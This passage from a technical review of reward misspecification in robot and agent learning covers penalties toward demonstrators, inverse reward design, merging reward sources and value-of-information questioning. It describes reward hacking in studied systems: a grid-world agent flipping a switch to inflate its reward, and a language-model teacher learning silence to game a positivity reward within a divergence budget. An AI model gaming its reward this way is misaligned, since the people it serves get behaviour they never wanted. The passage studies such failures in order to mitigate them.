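In traffic and glucose control, the occupancy penalty closed about 85% of the gap between the base policy and a policy trained on the true reward, compared with about 20% in the pandemic task. Matching actions worked nearly as well in traffic, but in glucose control it only kept the policy from getting much worse than its base.

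These results depend on choosing the weight well. In traffic, the best weight for the chi-squared penalty on states and actions was 0.00004. At half that weight, some of the five runs performed very badly, and at a quarter of it the median return was −54.35, nearly as bad as with no penalty. In glucose control, the learner beat the base policy at weights from 0.005 to 0.025, but at 0.05 its return fell to −113.3, well below the base policy's. A stronger penalty ought to keep the learner closer to the base policy, so this failure probably comes from the training procedure rather than the objective.

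Laidlaw and colleagues chose the best weights using the true return. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), which uses the method as a baseline, likewise chooses the type of divergence by its performance under the true reward. A designer who has forgotten the rug cannot do this. The formula for λ does not help much either, because calculating r also requires the true reward. In both traffic and glucose control, the best weight was a fifth of σ_R~, which is what the formula prescribes for a correlation of 0.98.

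The base policies were cloned from a standard model of human driving for traffic and a tuned insulin controller for glucose. Real demonstrators would be less consistent than these computed controllers.

### When no weight works

Even a designer who knew the true reward might not find a suitable weight. Suppose there is also a five-step route over bare floor that nobody demonstrated. It does no harm and is worth 5 under both rewards. The detour is worth 3 and the rug route 6 under R~. For the penalised objective to put the bare floor first, λ has to satisfy two conditions:

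5 − λ·D_floor > 3

5 − λ·D_floor > 6 − λ·D_rug

If the bare-floor route is a distance of 2 from the demonstrations and the rug route a distance of 4, any λ between 0.5 and 1 works. If the rug route is only 2.5 away, no λ works, because it would have to be both below 1 and above 2. In general, a suitable λ exists only if the rug route is more than 1.5 times as far from the demonstrations as the bare-floor route. There is no particular reason to expect this, since the demonstrators avoided both.

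Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, ran this check on four small grid worlds. For each, they trained a safe policy, a policy that exploits the specified reward, and a policy trained on the true reward. They then tested whether any positive weight ranks the policy trained on the true reward above both others. The table gives the percentage of ten training runs in which such a weight exists. They made the policies random in two ways, either by choosing actions with probabilities that rise with their value (softmax) or by usually taking the best action and occasionally a random one.

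| Random choice | Divergence | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | √χ² | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Softmax | KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Occasional random action | √χ² | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| Occasional random action | KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

In nine of the sixteen combinations, no run had a suitable weight. Rocks and Diamonds was the worst case. The agent should collect diamonds, but it can flip a switch that raises the observed reward for a rock from −1 to +10. A weight large enough to cancel this false gain also cancels the much smaller gain from collecting diamonds better.

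The tomato results look inconsistent with those of Laidlaw and colleagues, whose penalty worked very well in a similar grid world. The difference in base policies may explain this. Laidlaw and colleagues trained theirs on the true reward and then added a 10% chance of a random action, so it was already close to the best policy. Opryshko and colleagues trained theirs briefly in a version of the task without the exploit, so it had more room for improvement. If so, the penalty works well when demonstrators are skilled but slightly erratic, and helps less when the robot needs to behave quite differently from them.

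The test is also strict because it considers only three fixed policies. A penalised learner could settle on a fourth policy that is better than the safe one but not the best. The learner with ten demonstrators did so when it mixed two routes and more than doubled its true return.

Opryshko and colleagues' own method doesn't use the base policy. It trains two copies of the learner, one with a new piece of experience and one without, and discards the experience if the copy trained with it scores lower under the learner's current estimates of reward and value. In their tasks, this did about as well as training on the true reward. It would not protect the rug, though, because those estimates come from R~ and a policy that crosses the rug scores higher under them. Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit for CoastRunners, where the specified reward favours the wrong behaviour.

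### Staying close to an imperfect copy

The penalty measures distance from the clone, while the designer cares about distance from the person. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a learner can be close to the clone without being close to the person. At the fork, the person never crosses the rug and the clone crosses it 1% of the time, so the KL divergence from the person to the clone is only 0.01. A learner that behaves exactly like the clone receives no penalty, but its KL divergence from the person is infinite because it sometimes crosses the rug, which the person never does.

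An optimiser will search for such errors. If the optimised policy is certain to cross where the clone crosses 1% of the time, the penalty is log 100, or 4.6 nats (the unit for divergences calculated with natural logarithms). A designer might consider that large for a single decision, but it may be small over a long episode, particularly if one departure leads into situations where the clone no longer predicts what the person would do.

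Cohen and colleagues prove a version of this for an idealised imitator that considers every computable explanation of the person's behaviour and gives simpler ones more weight. When something happens for the first time, the data so far fit both the explanation that the person will carry on as usual and the explanation that the person will now switch to maximising the specified reward. The imitator therefore has to give the second explanation some probability. If describing the switch takes 20 additional bits, a learner can follow the reward-maximising policy indefinitely while diverging from the imitator by only about 20 bits, or 14 nats, in total. More demonstrations help very slowly, because there are always more simple events that have never happened before.

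Real clones imitate imperfectly, so the researchers also ran an experiment with a language model, Mixtral, which served as both teacher and student in a written conversation. They trained the teacher by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for how positive the student's replies sounded, and limited its total KL divergence from the original model to 10 or 20 nats per conversation. The teacher learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and received half the maximum reward, and silence left room for many such replies. Most of the permitted divergence was used on the first few silences. After that, the original model also predicted more silence, so staying silent added almost no divergence.

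A policy within 10 nats of the model can do things to which the model assigns a probability of about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real teachers would keep ignoring a student who was talking to them. Another language model compared transcripts and judged the original teacher better than the 20-nat teacher in 88.7% of pairs and better than the 10-nat teacher in 84.7%. In longer conversations, the teacher was silent about as often as in shorter ones under the 10-nat limit, and more often under the 20-nat limit. A limit on the average divergence per step can therefore be misleading, because a longer task allows a larger total divergence, which the learner can concentrate in one decisive departure.

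The experiment supports part of the theory, because the learner exploits simple behaviour that the imitator fails to rule out. But that behaviour, silence, is simple in itself, not because it maximises reward.

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues suggest a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the person gives it. If three models put the chance of crossing the rug at 0%, 1% and 5%, the imitator uses 0%, so crossing would incur an infinite penalty. It takes the detour with 95% probability and asks a person for help with the remaining 5%. If one of the plausible models is correct, staying close to this imitator guarantees staying close to the person. The researchers had no practical way to compute such an imitator, so they did not test it.

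### Courtesy from half an hour of driving

Driving offers a direct test of whether the penalty preserves habits that the reward leaves out. In *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024) trained simulated cars by self-play, with copies of the same policy driving all the cars. A car's only reward was 1 for reaching its destination. The researchers deliberately left safe distances and road rules out of the reward so that the cars would have to learn them by imitation. They cloned a policy from 30 minutes of recorded driving and penalised the self-play policy for departing from the cloned policy's actions.

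The researchers tested how the cars would cope with people by putting one car at a time into replays of recorded traffic, in 10,000 scenes not used in training.

| Policy | Reached the destination | Collided | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone alone | 44.0% | 14.4% | 19.1% |
| Self-play, no penalty | 67.4% | 27.3% | 7.0% |
| Self-play with penalty | 76.3% | 14.7% | 9.3% |

Self-play alone made the cars more capable than the clone, but they collided almost twice as often. With the penalty, the collision rate stayed at about the clone's level and more cars arrived. The learner also didn't copy everything. Replaying the recorded drivers' actions in the simulator took the car off the road more than 12% of the time, because the reconstructed actions were inexact. When driving among copies of themselves in the training scenes, the penalised cars left the road in only 2% to 4% of cases.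 A Q-filter also aims to drop clumsy actions and keep good ones. The difference here is that leaving the road lost the car its reward, while driving too close often did not.

*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) repeated the idea on a much larger scale, with about 60 years of simulated driving. This time the reward also subtracted 1 for a collision or for leaving the road, so it covered the most obvious safety limits but still left out pace, following distance and giving way.

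| Measure | No penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes with a collision that the car caused | 2.1% | 0.6–0.7% |
| Collisions with a speed change above 15 mph | 23.3% | 2.0% |
| Scenes in which the car left the road | 0.6% | 1.2–1.4% |
| Average length of a trip | 38 steps | 64 steps |
| Average distance ahead of or behind the recorded driver | 13.3 m | 5.6 m |

The ranges cover clones trained on 30 minutes and on 3 hours of driving. With 30 hours, the share of scenes in which the car caused a collision was no lower, at 0.8%, but the share with any collision fell slightly, from 1.6% with 3 hours to 1.4%. With 10 minutes, the car caused fewer collisions than without a penalty but was involved in more overall.

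Trip length is the clearest evidence that the penalty preserved something the reward did not specify. This reward favours speed only through discounting, yet the cars rushed without the penalty. With the penalty, trips took two thirds longer and almost all the cars still arrived. Cornelisse and colleagues also report, from watching videos rather than counting, that the penalised cars left more space, gave way at intersections and did not cut in. They note that GIGAFLOW, an earlier self-play system, needed nine separately tuned reward terms to produce natural, cautious driving.

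Both studies penalise differences in actions rather than in occupancy measures. The scenes last only nine seconds, so small differences have little time to add up, and the choice may conflict less with Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem than it seems to. Action penalties also did well in Laidlaw and colleagues' own traffic task.

The form of the penalty may matter more. The driving studies use KL(π_base‖π), which reverses the two policies. This version is large when the learner neglects something that the base policy often does, but it penalises things that the base policy never does much less. At the fork, with a clone that never crosses the rug and a λ of 1, the best policy under this penalty crosses on two trips out of three. It stops crossing only when λ reaches 3. With the same clone, KL(π‖π_base) would rule out crossing at any weight. The driving version therefore seems better suited to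 habits, such as keeping a normal pace, than to limits that the robot must never break.

Recorded traffic is also a limited test of courtesy. On the 200 most difficult scenes, the penalised cars caused collisions in 2.1% to 2.8% of cases, partly because a recorded car sometimes cut in and left no room to avoid it. A replayed driver cannot brake for a car that pushes in, so these tests detect only collisions. They do not measure how often the car would have forced another driver to slow down, which Sun and colleagues' courtesy term was designed to capture.

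## Combining the written reward, demonstrations and questions

A designer who knows that the robot should stay off the rug can write the missing term into the reward. If R~ subtracts 5 points for dirtying the rug, crossing scores 1 and the detour scores 3. An accurate critic then rates the detour higher, so a Q-filter keeps the demonstrated detour and still drops the fumbled blocks. On this view, demonstrations only speed up learning, and the learner is right to override them whenever its critic is accurate. The robot hands that learned to handle fragile objects worked this way, because their reward penalised force.

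### The case for writing the limit down

Other engineers can read a written limit and argue about the number. A tester can put rugs in twenty rooms and count the crossings, and a separate program can block the forbidden action. None of this is possible if the caution exists only in demonstrations, where nobody can look up how close the robot may pass to a child. Saisubramanian and colleagues add that keeping such a penalty separate from the task reward makes the trade-off easier for users to understand and control, and lets engineers update the penalty without damaging the part of the model that does the task.

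The usual reply is that nobody can list every constraint. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, point out that a designer has to specify what to do and also "the much larger space of what not to do". These limits are easy to forget because our surroundings already satisfy them. For example, nobody thinks about a vase that is standing unbroken. Saisubramanian and colleagues also mention cultural differences between developers and users, and differences among users in how much dirt they will tolerate.

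Writing a constraint also creates new specification problems. To implement "keep off the rug", a designer has to build a rug detector, decide whether doormats count as rugs and set a penalty of the right size.

A designer who has thought of a hazard, such as the rug, should still write it down. But some limits will stay unwritten, so the robot needs a way to treat its reward as incomplete.

### The written reward as evidence

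Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the written reward as an observation about what the designer wants. Their method, inverse reward design, assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the environment where they test them. If M is that environment, the probability of writing R~ when the true reward is R is

P(R~ | R, M) ∝ exp( β · E[ true return of a robot that optimises R~ in M ] )

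where β measures how good the designer is at choosing rewards. Bayes' rule turns this round to give the probability of each true reward:

P(R | R~, M) ∝ P(R~ | R, M) · P(R)

Suppose the designer chose between a reward with no rug penalty and one with a penalty of 5, that β is 1, and that the test room contained the fork. A designer who minds the dirt gets a true return of 1 from the first reward and 3 from the second, so leaves out the penalty with probability 0.12. For a designer who doesn't mind the dirt, the returns are 6 and 3, and the probability is 0.95. The omission is therefore about eight times as likely if the designer doesn't mind the dirt.

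If the test room had no rug, a reward with a term for rugs and one without would have produced the same behaviour there. The designer had no reason to prefer either, so the omission is no evidence of whether the designer cares about rugs. A robot can infer that something missing from its reward doesn't matter only if that thing was present during testing. Engineers would therefore need to record where they tested.

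The exact calculation takes a lot of computing because it requires solving a planning problem for every reward the designer might have written. One shortcut is to optimise R~ in the test environment and treat the resulting behaviour as a set of demonstrations, where β sets the number of demonstrations. The written reward then counts as a demonstration of good behaviour in the rooms the designer had in mind.

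### Planning for the worst plausible reward

Knowing that the reward is uncertain does not protect the rug if the robot maximises the average. Suppose the robot draws three plausible rewards from its posterior, with rug penalties of 0, 2 and 5. Crossing is worth 3.7 on average, which beats the detour's 3. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead choose the trajectory τ with the best worst case:

τ* = argmax_τ min_i R_i(τ)

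In the worst case crossing is worth 1, so the robot goes around.

Only differences between rewards affect what is best, so the worst case needs a reference point, a behaviour whose value the program subtracts under each R_i. The researchers tried several, and the behaviour from the training environment worked best. They did not try a demonstration, but it would be a natural choice here:

τ* = argmax_τ min_i [ R_i(τ) − R_i(τ_demo) ]

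The demonstrated route always scores 0, so the robot leaves it only for a route that scores better under every sampled reward. Crossing the rug scores 3, 1 and −2 under the three sampled rewards, so the robot stays on the detour. A four-step route over bare floor scores 3 under all three, so the robot takes it. Dropping a block wastes time, which any plausible reward would penalize, so the robot would not copy that mistake either. This is close to how we would want a learner with both a written reward and a careful demonstrator to behave, provided its features distinguish rug from floor.

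The experiments used a small grid world called Lavaland. The designer tested a reward on a map that was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the robot then faced maps on which 5% of the cells were lava. A robot that took the reward literally often drove through the lava, while one that used inverse reward design with worst-case planning mostly avoided it. In a second version, the robot had two sensors whose readings always matched in training, but on the new map some cells registered as the target on one sensor and as grass on the other. The robot that planned for the worst case went to a target that registered on both.

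In a harder version, the robot had no indicator for lava, only 50 raw measurements per cell. The method still worked when the designer had fitted the reward directly to those measurements. It did worse when a classifier first sorted each cell into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could label lava as the target before any reasoning about rewards began.

Worst-case planning avoids everything unfamiliar, including good things. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold, and expect that the robot will need to ask the designer follow-up questions. Their method also assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features and that the environment is small enough to plan in explicitly.

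### When two sources disagree

A robot might estimate one reward from what the designer wrote and another from what people demonstrated. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, ask what it should believe if the two conflict. Their example is Alice, who says that she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. The textbook answer is to multiply the likelihoods:

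P(R | R~₁, R~₂) ∝ P(R) · P(R~₁ | R) · P(R~₂ | R)

This is correct if both models of how the evidence arose are correct. Suppose the written reward implies a rug penalty of 0 and the demonstrations imply 10, each with a normally distributed error of standard deviation 1. The product is a normal distribution around 5 with a standard deviation of 0.7. The robot is then more confident than it would be with either source alone, but in a value that is almost impossible according to either source alone. If the true penalty is 10, the robot will cross the rug whenever that saves 7 points, and be 99.8% sure that it is right. If the true penalty is 0, it will take the detour at the fork and be just as sure.

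At least one source must be wrong, and the researchers want the robot to retreat to a broader distribution. They set out four desiderata:

- The distribution should include rewards that take each feature's weight from either source, in case each source is wrong about a different feature.
- It should include intermediate trade-offs. If Alice says she wants the shortest flight but usually books the cheapest, the robot should consider the flights in between.
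- Where both sources lead to the same behaviour, most rewards in the distribution should lead to it too.
- The behaviours that the two sources favour should come up about equally often.

Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD) combines two rewards by simulating the behaviour they produce. It draws a random proportion, simulates a batch of trajectories in which that share optimises the first reward and the rest optimise the second, and infers a single reward that would explain the whole batch. Repeating this gives a distribution over rewards. A variant, MIRD-IF, also simulates behaviour for rewards that take some weights from the first reward and the others from the second.

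| Method | Separate errors in each feature | Intermediate trade-offs | Keeps what the sources agree on | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding the two rewards | No | No | Only if all behaviour agrees | No |
| Multiplying normal likelihoods | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| MIRD | No | No | Yes, feature by feature | Yes |
| MIRD-IF | Yes | Yes | Only if every combination of weights agrees | Yes |

Krasheninnikov and colleagues prove that behaviour under any reward in MIRD's distribution is a mixture of the behaviours under the written reward and the demonstrations. The true return is therefore never lower than the worse of the two. At the fork, the written reward leads to a true return of 1 and the demonstrations to 3, so MIRD guarantees a return of at least 1. This guarantee is modest, but adding the rewards together can produce behaviour that fits neither source.

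They tested the methods in a simulated kitchen where a robot can turn flour into pasta, or into dough and then into cake or toast. None of these steps is reversible. The robot chose its actions by subtracting a penalty for lost options,

Impact(s,a) = E_R[ max( Q_R(s, wait) − Q_R(s,a), 0 ) ]

which is the average drop in what it could still achieve under the rewards it considers possible.

In one test, one source strongly favoured cake, the other strongly favoured toast, and both mildly favoured pasta. MIRD made dough, which can become cake or toast but not pasta, while MIRD-IF left the flour alone. Making dough is better if one of the sources is right, but leaving the flour alone is better if each source overrated its favourite. The researchers count each result as a success on one desideratum and a failure on another.

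When both sources favoured cake, the robot baked one under every method except multiplying normal likelihoods, where a 22% chance that cake was bad stopped it. When one source favoured only toast and the other favoured only cake, but less strongly, adding the rewards always produced toast. With the two MIRD methods, the stronger reward was least likely to decide the outcome, although the robot sometimes did nothing.

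These experiments all used a toy environment with five random seeds. MIRD also has to run a full reward inference for every sample, which could be too slow for a real robot.

### A learned penalty and a limited delay

Saisubramanian and colleagues leave the task reward as it is and learn a second function, a penalty for side effects, from feedback after deployment. The agent then minimises this penalty while giving up no more than a fixed amount of task value, the slack δ:

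minimise E[ total penalty ] subject to V*(s₀) − V_π(s₀) ≤ δ

Here V* is the best possible task value from the starting state s₀, and V_π is the value of the policy the agent chooses. This method minimises the cost subject to a cap on the loss of reward, whereas a constrained Markov decision process maximises the reward subject to a cap on the cost.

At the fork, the detour loses 3 points, so the agent may take it only if the slack is at least 3. The agent uses its slack only where it has learned that doing so prevents harm, whereas a Q-filter with a tolerance also preserves mistakes in the demonstrations.

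Given the actions that cause side effects, the programme can calculate the smallest sufficient slack. It solves the task with all actions available, solves it again without the harmful ones, and subtracts the second value from the first, which gives 6 − 3 = 3 at the fork. The formal definition of the allowed actions is stricter. Each action may lose at most (1 − γ)δ, so that the losses can never add up to more than δ. With γ at 0.95, a single decision that loses 3 points would need a slack of 60. Like the relative tolerance in Rigter and colleagues' filter, this limit allows caution more easily when it loses a little reward at each of many steps than when it loses a lot at one.

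The agent will also use up all its slack even when doing so reduces side effects only slightly. Because the task always comes first, the method is better suited to protecting rugs than protecting people, and Saisubramanian and colleagues restrict it to side effects that are undesirable but not dangerous.

### Which feedback teaches the penalty

The researchers compared several ways of learning the penalty.

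| Feedback | What the person does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Exact penalties | Gives a number for randomly chosen actions | People seldom know the number |
| Strict approval | Rejects any action with a side effect | Mild and severe harm look the same |
| Lenient approval | Rejects only severe side effects | The agent never learns about mild ones |
| Corrections | Watches, interrupts and supplies a better action | Somebody has to watch constantly |
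| Demonstrations | Performs the whole task | No information about places the person did not go |

In the last form, the agent compares the person's action in each state with the best action for the task alone, and assigns a fixed penalty to its own action wherever the two differ. At the fork, this marks the shortcut as harmful. But this mismatch rule ignores why the actions differ, so it also penalises the agent for steering more smoothly than the person or for choosing another route that is just as good.

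One test domain was the box and the rug, on 15 by 15 grids. The other was a car that could drive through puddles slowly, at a cost of 2, or fast, at a cost of 1. Splashing carried a penalty of 5, or 10 if a pedestrian was near. A statistical model used features such as surface type and speed to generalise the feedback. The tests allowed up to 7,000 queries, so the answers presumably came from a program standing in for a person.

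Corrections needed the fewest samples. Exact penalties and strict approval greatly reduced the side effects after 500 queries. Demonstrations did better than no feedback, but adding more did not always help, partly because they contained few examples of what to avoid. Where the agent could avoid all side effects, the slack it needed was typically within 15% of the expected cost of the task, so caution reduced task performance only slightly in these domains.

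Strict approval did less well when some harm was unavoidable, because the agent could not tell which harm was milder. When the researchers removed the surface type from the features, the agent could not learn to avoid rugs properly from any kind of feedback. If rug covers the whole floor, no policy can avoid it. For such cases, Saisubramanian and colleagues suggest changing the environment, for instance by having someone remove the rug.

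A robot can use different kinds of feedback as it learns. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) describes a method in which the robot groups similar states and asks for feedback more often in the groups where its predictions have been wrong. The robot chooses a feedback format based on how much it would learn, how much effort the format takes, and how likely the person is to respond. The method assumes that every answer is accurate.

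### What people leave behind

The state of a room provides some evidence about what to be careful with, even before anyone gives a demonstration. Shah and colleagues argue that people have arranged the environments they live in to suit themselves. If Alice has been walking around a room for some time and the vase in the middle is intact, she probably cares about the vase.

Their algorithm treats the present state s₀ as the last frame of a film whose earlier frames are missing. It adds up the probabilities of all the pasts that could have led there:

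P(s₀ | R) = Σ P(past trajectory ending in s₀ | R)

and looks for the reward that makes the present state most likely. Suppose people have pushed three boxes to the kitchen and the rug is still clean. At β = 1, the clean rug favours a constraint by about 9,400 to 1, exactly as three observed detours would, although nobody recorded the trips. If nobody has ever pushed a box through the room, the clean rug is not evidence of anything.

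Shah and colleagues combined the inferred reward with the specified one and compared the result with two penalties, one for any difference from the starting state and one for making states unreachable. All three methods kept the robot from breaking a vase in its path. In a room with a moving toy train, the penalty for differing from the starting state led the robot to break the train at once, since a broken train stays where it is. When the train needed a new battery that the specified reward did not mention, both penalties discouraged the robot from using one. With the combined reward, the robot saw a running train and a missing battery, and delivered the next battery.

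The robot failed to avoid a vase that stood far from Alice's route. She would never have broken that vase whatever she wanted, so the robot could not learn her preferences from finding it intact. The robot did better when it did not know where Alice had started, because it then also considered routes on which she might have broken the vase.

The algorithm needs an estimate of how long Alice has been acting. If the estimate is too long, the robot still learns what to leave alone, but it may infer that she hardly wanted the two apples she picked. The algorithm also needs hand-written features and full knowledge of how the environment works. Its biggest limitation here is that many kinds of care leave no trace. A room looks the same whether people passed each other at one metre or at ten centimetres, so only a demonstration can show the difference.

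The inferred reward tends to favour keeping things as they are, while the task usually requires changing something. Shah and colleagues balanced the two with an adjustable weight, but suggested that the robot might do better to tell Alice about the conflict and ask her what to do.

### When to ask

A question is worth asking if the answer might change what the robot does and the change matters more than the interruption. Suppose the critic's lead is D, and there is a probability p that the shortcut carries an omitted cost ΔC larger than D. Without asking, the robot takes whichever route is better on average. An honest answer lets it take the right route either way, which improves its expected true return by

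min[ p(ΔC − D), (1 − p)D ]

The value of asking a question can never exceed D, the reward gained by taking the shortcut. If the shortcut gains only a tenth of a point and asking lowers the reward by half a point, the robot should decide on the evidence it has. It should ask questions when the possible gain in specified reward is large.

The probability p depends on how consistently people avoid the shortcut. The table uses the odds from constraint inference, with a prior of 1 in 1,000, β = 1, a lead of 3, and a penalty of 0.5 for asking a question.

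| Detours seen | Chance of a constraint | If breaking it costs 5 | If breaking it costs 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | Cross | Cross |
| 1 | 2% | Cross | Ask |
| 2 | 31% | Ask | Ask |
| 3 | 90% | Go around | Go around |

After three detours, the robot is confident enough to follow the demonstrators without asking. But it can use an answer more than once. If it will pass this fork ten times, asking after three detours gains 2.9 points in total, which makes the question worthwhile again. Asking is also more valuable if the robot suspects that a joystick or a habit caused the detours.

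In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) built an assistant that decides in this way. It uses a language model to propose what the user might want and simulate the user's answers, and it asks a question only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking. They tested it on simulated cooking tasks with hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk. With examples of other users to learn from, it satisfied 59% of familiar users' preferences and 56% of new users'. An assistant specially trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. Even an assistant that always asked did about 6 percentage points worse than theirs.

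In a separate question-answering test, the assistant asked fewer questions when the user could easily correct it afterwards. A robot should presumably ask before dirtying a rug, but might just try a different shelf for the cups. *Act or Clarify?* (2026), a study of human communication, similarly explains people's choice between acting and asking by the regret they expect from acting on a wrong guess.

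The wording of the question matters too. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a robot that checks how much each feature varies across demonstrations. If a person always keeps a coffee cup upright but carries it past a laptop at widely varying distances, the robot assumes that the person attended to the cup's orientation. It cannot tell whether the laptop was unimportant or the person had too much else to think about, so it says that it is unsure about the laptop and requests more demonstrations. In simulation and with a real robot arm, this method recovered people's rewards significantly better than asking random questions or passively collecting more data.

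Giving more demonstrations is hard for someone who has already struggled with them, so in *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) the person only has to choose between two trajectories that differ in the doubtful feature. The robot starts with firm beliefs about the features that the person demonstrated consistently and none about the neglected ones. When it asked few questions, this method outperformed standard preference learning by up to 30.8% in simulation. In a user study, the better starting beliefs and an explanation of what to look at each helped, and together they helped more. *CRED* (2026) generates comparisons from imagined alternatives and specially designed environments, and 25 participants found its questions less mentally demanding and easier to judge than those from the baseline methods.

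These robots ask about features that people demonstrated inconsistently. If everybody avoided a rug, the robot would treat the rug as well taught and would not ask about it, even if its critic rated crossing much higher than avoiding it. That is sensible when there is no written reward to conflict with the demonstrations. A learner with a Q-filter does have a written reward and already computes the lead D, so it could ask a person wherever D is large and the demonstrators agree, instead of dropping the cloning loss. None of these studies tested this rule for when to ask.

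The robot's features must also represent what it is asking about. Without a feature for rugs, it can still show a person the two routes, but it may attribute the answer to the lamp.

Current agents also don't reliably ask clarifying questions unprompted. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that language models generally asked for clarification less as they reasoned more, apparently because they used the extra reasoning to improve their answer to their first interpretation of the request. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) trained agents on examples of actions they must not take, but none of the trained versions learned to ask which contact was meant when a new request could refer to more than one.
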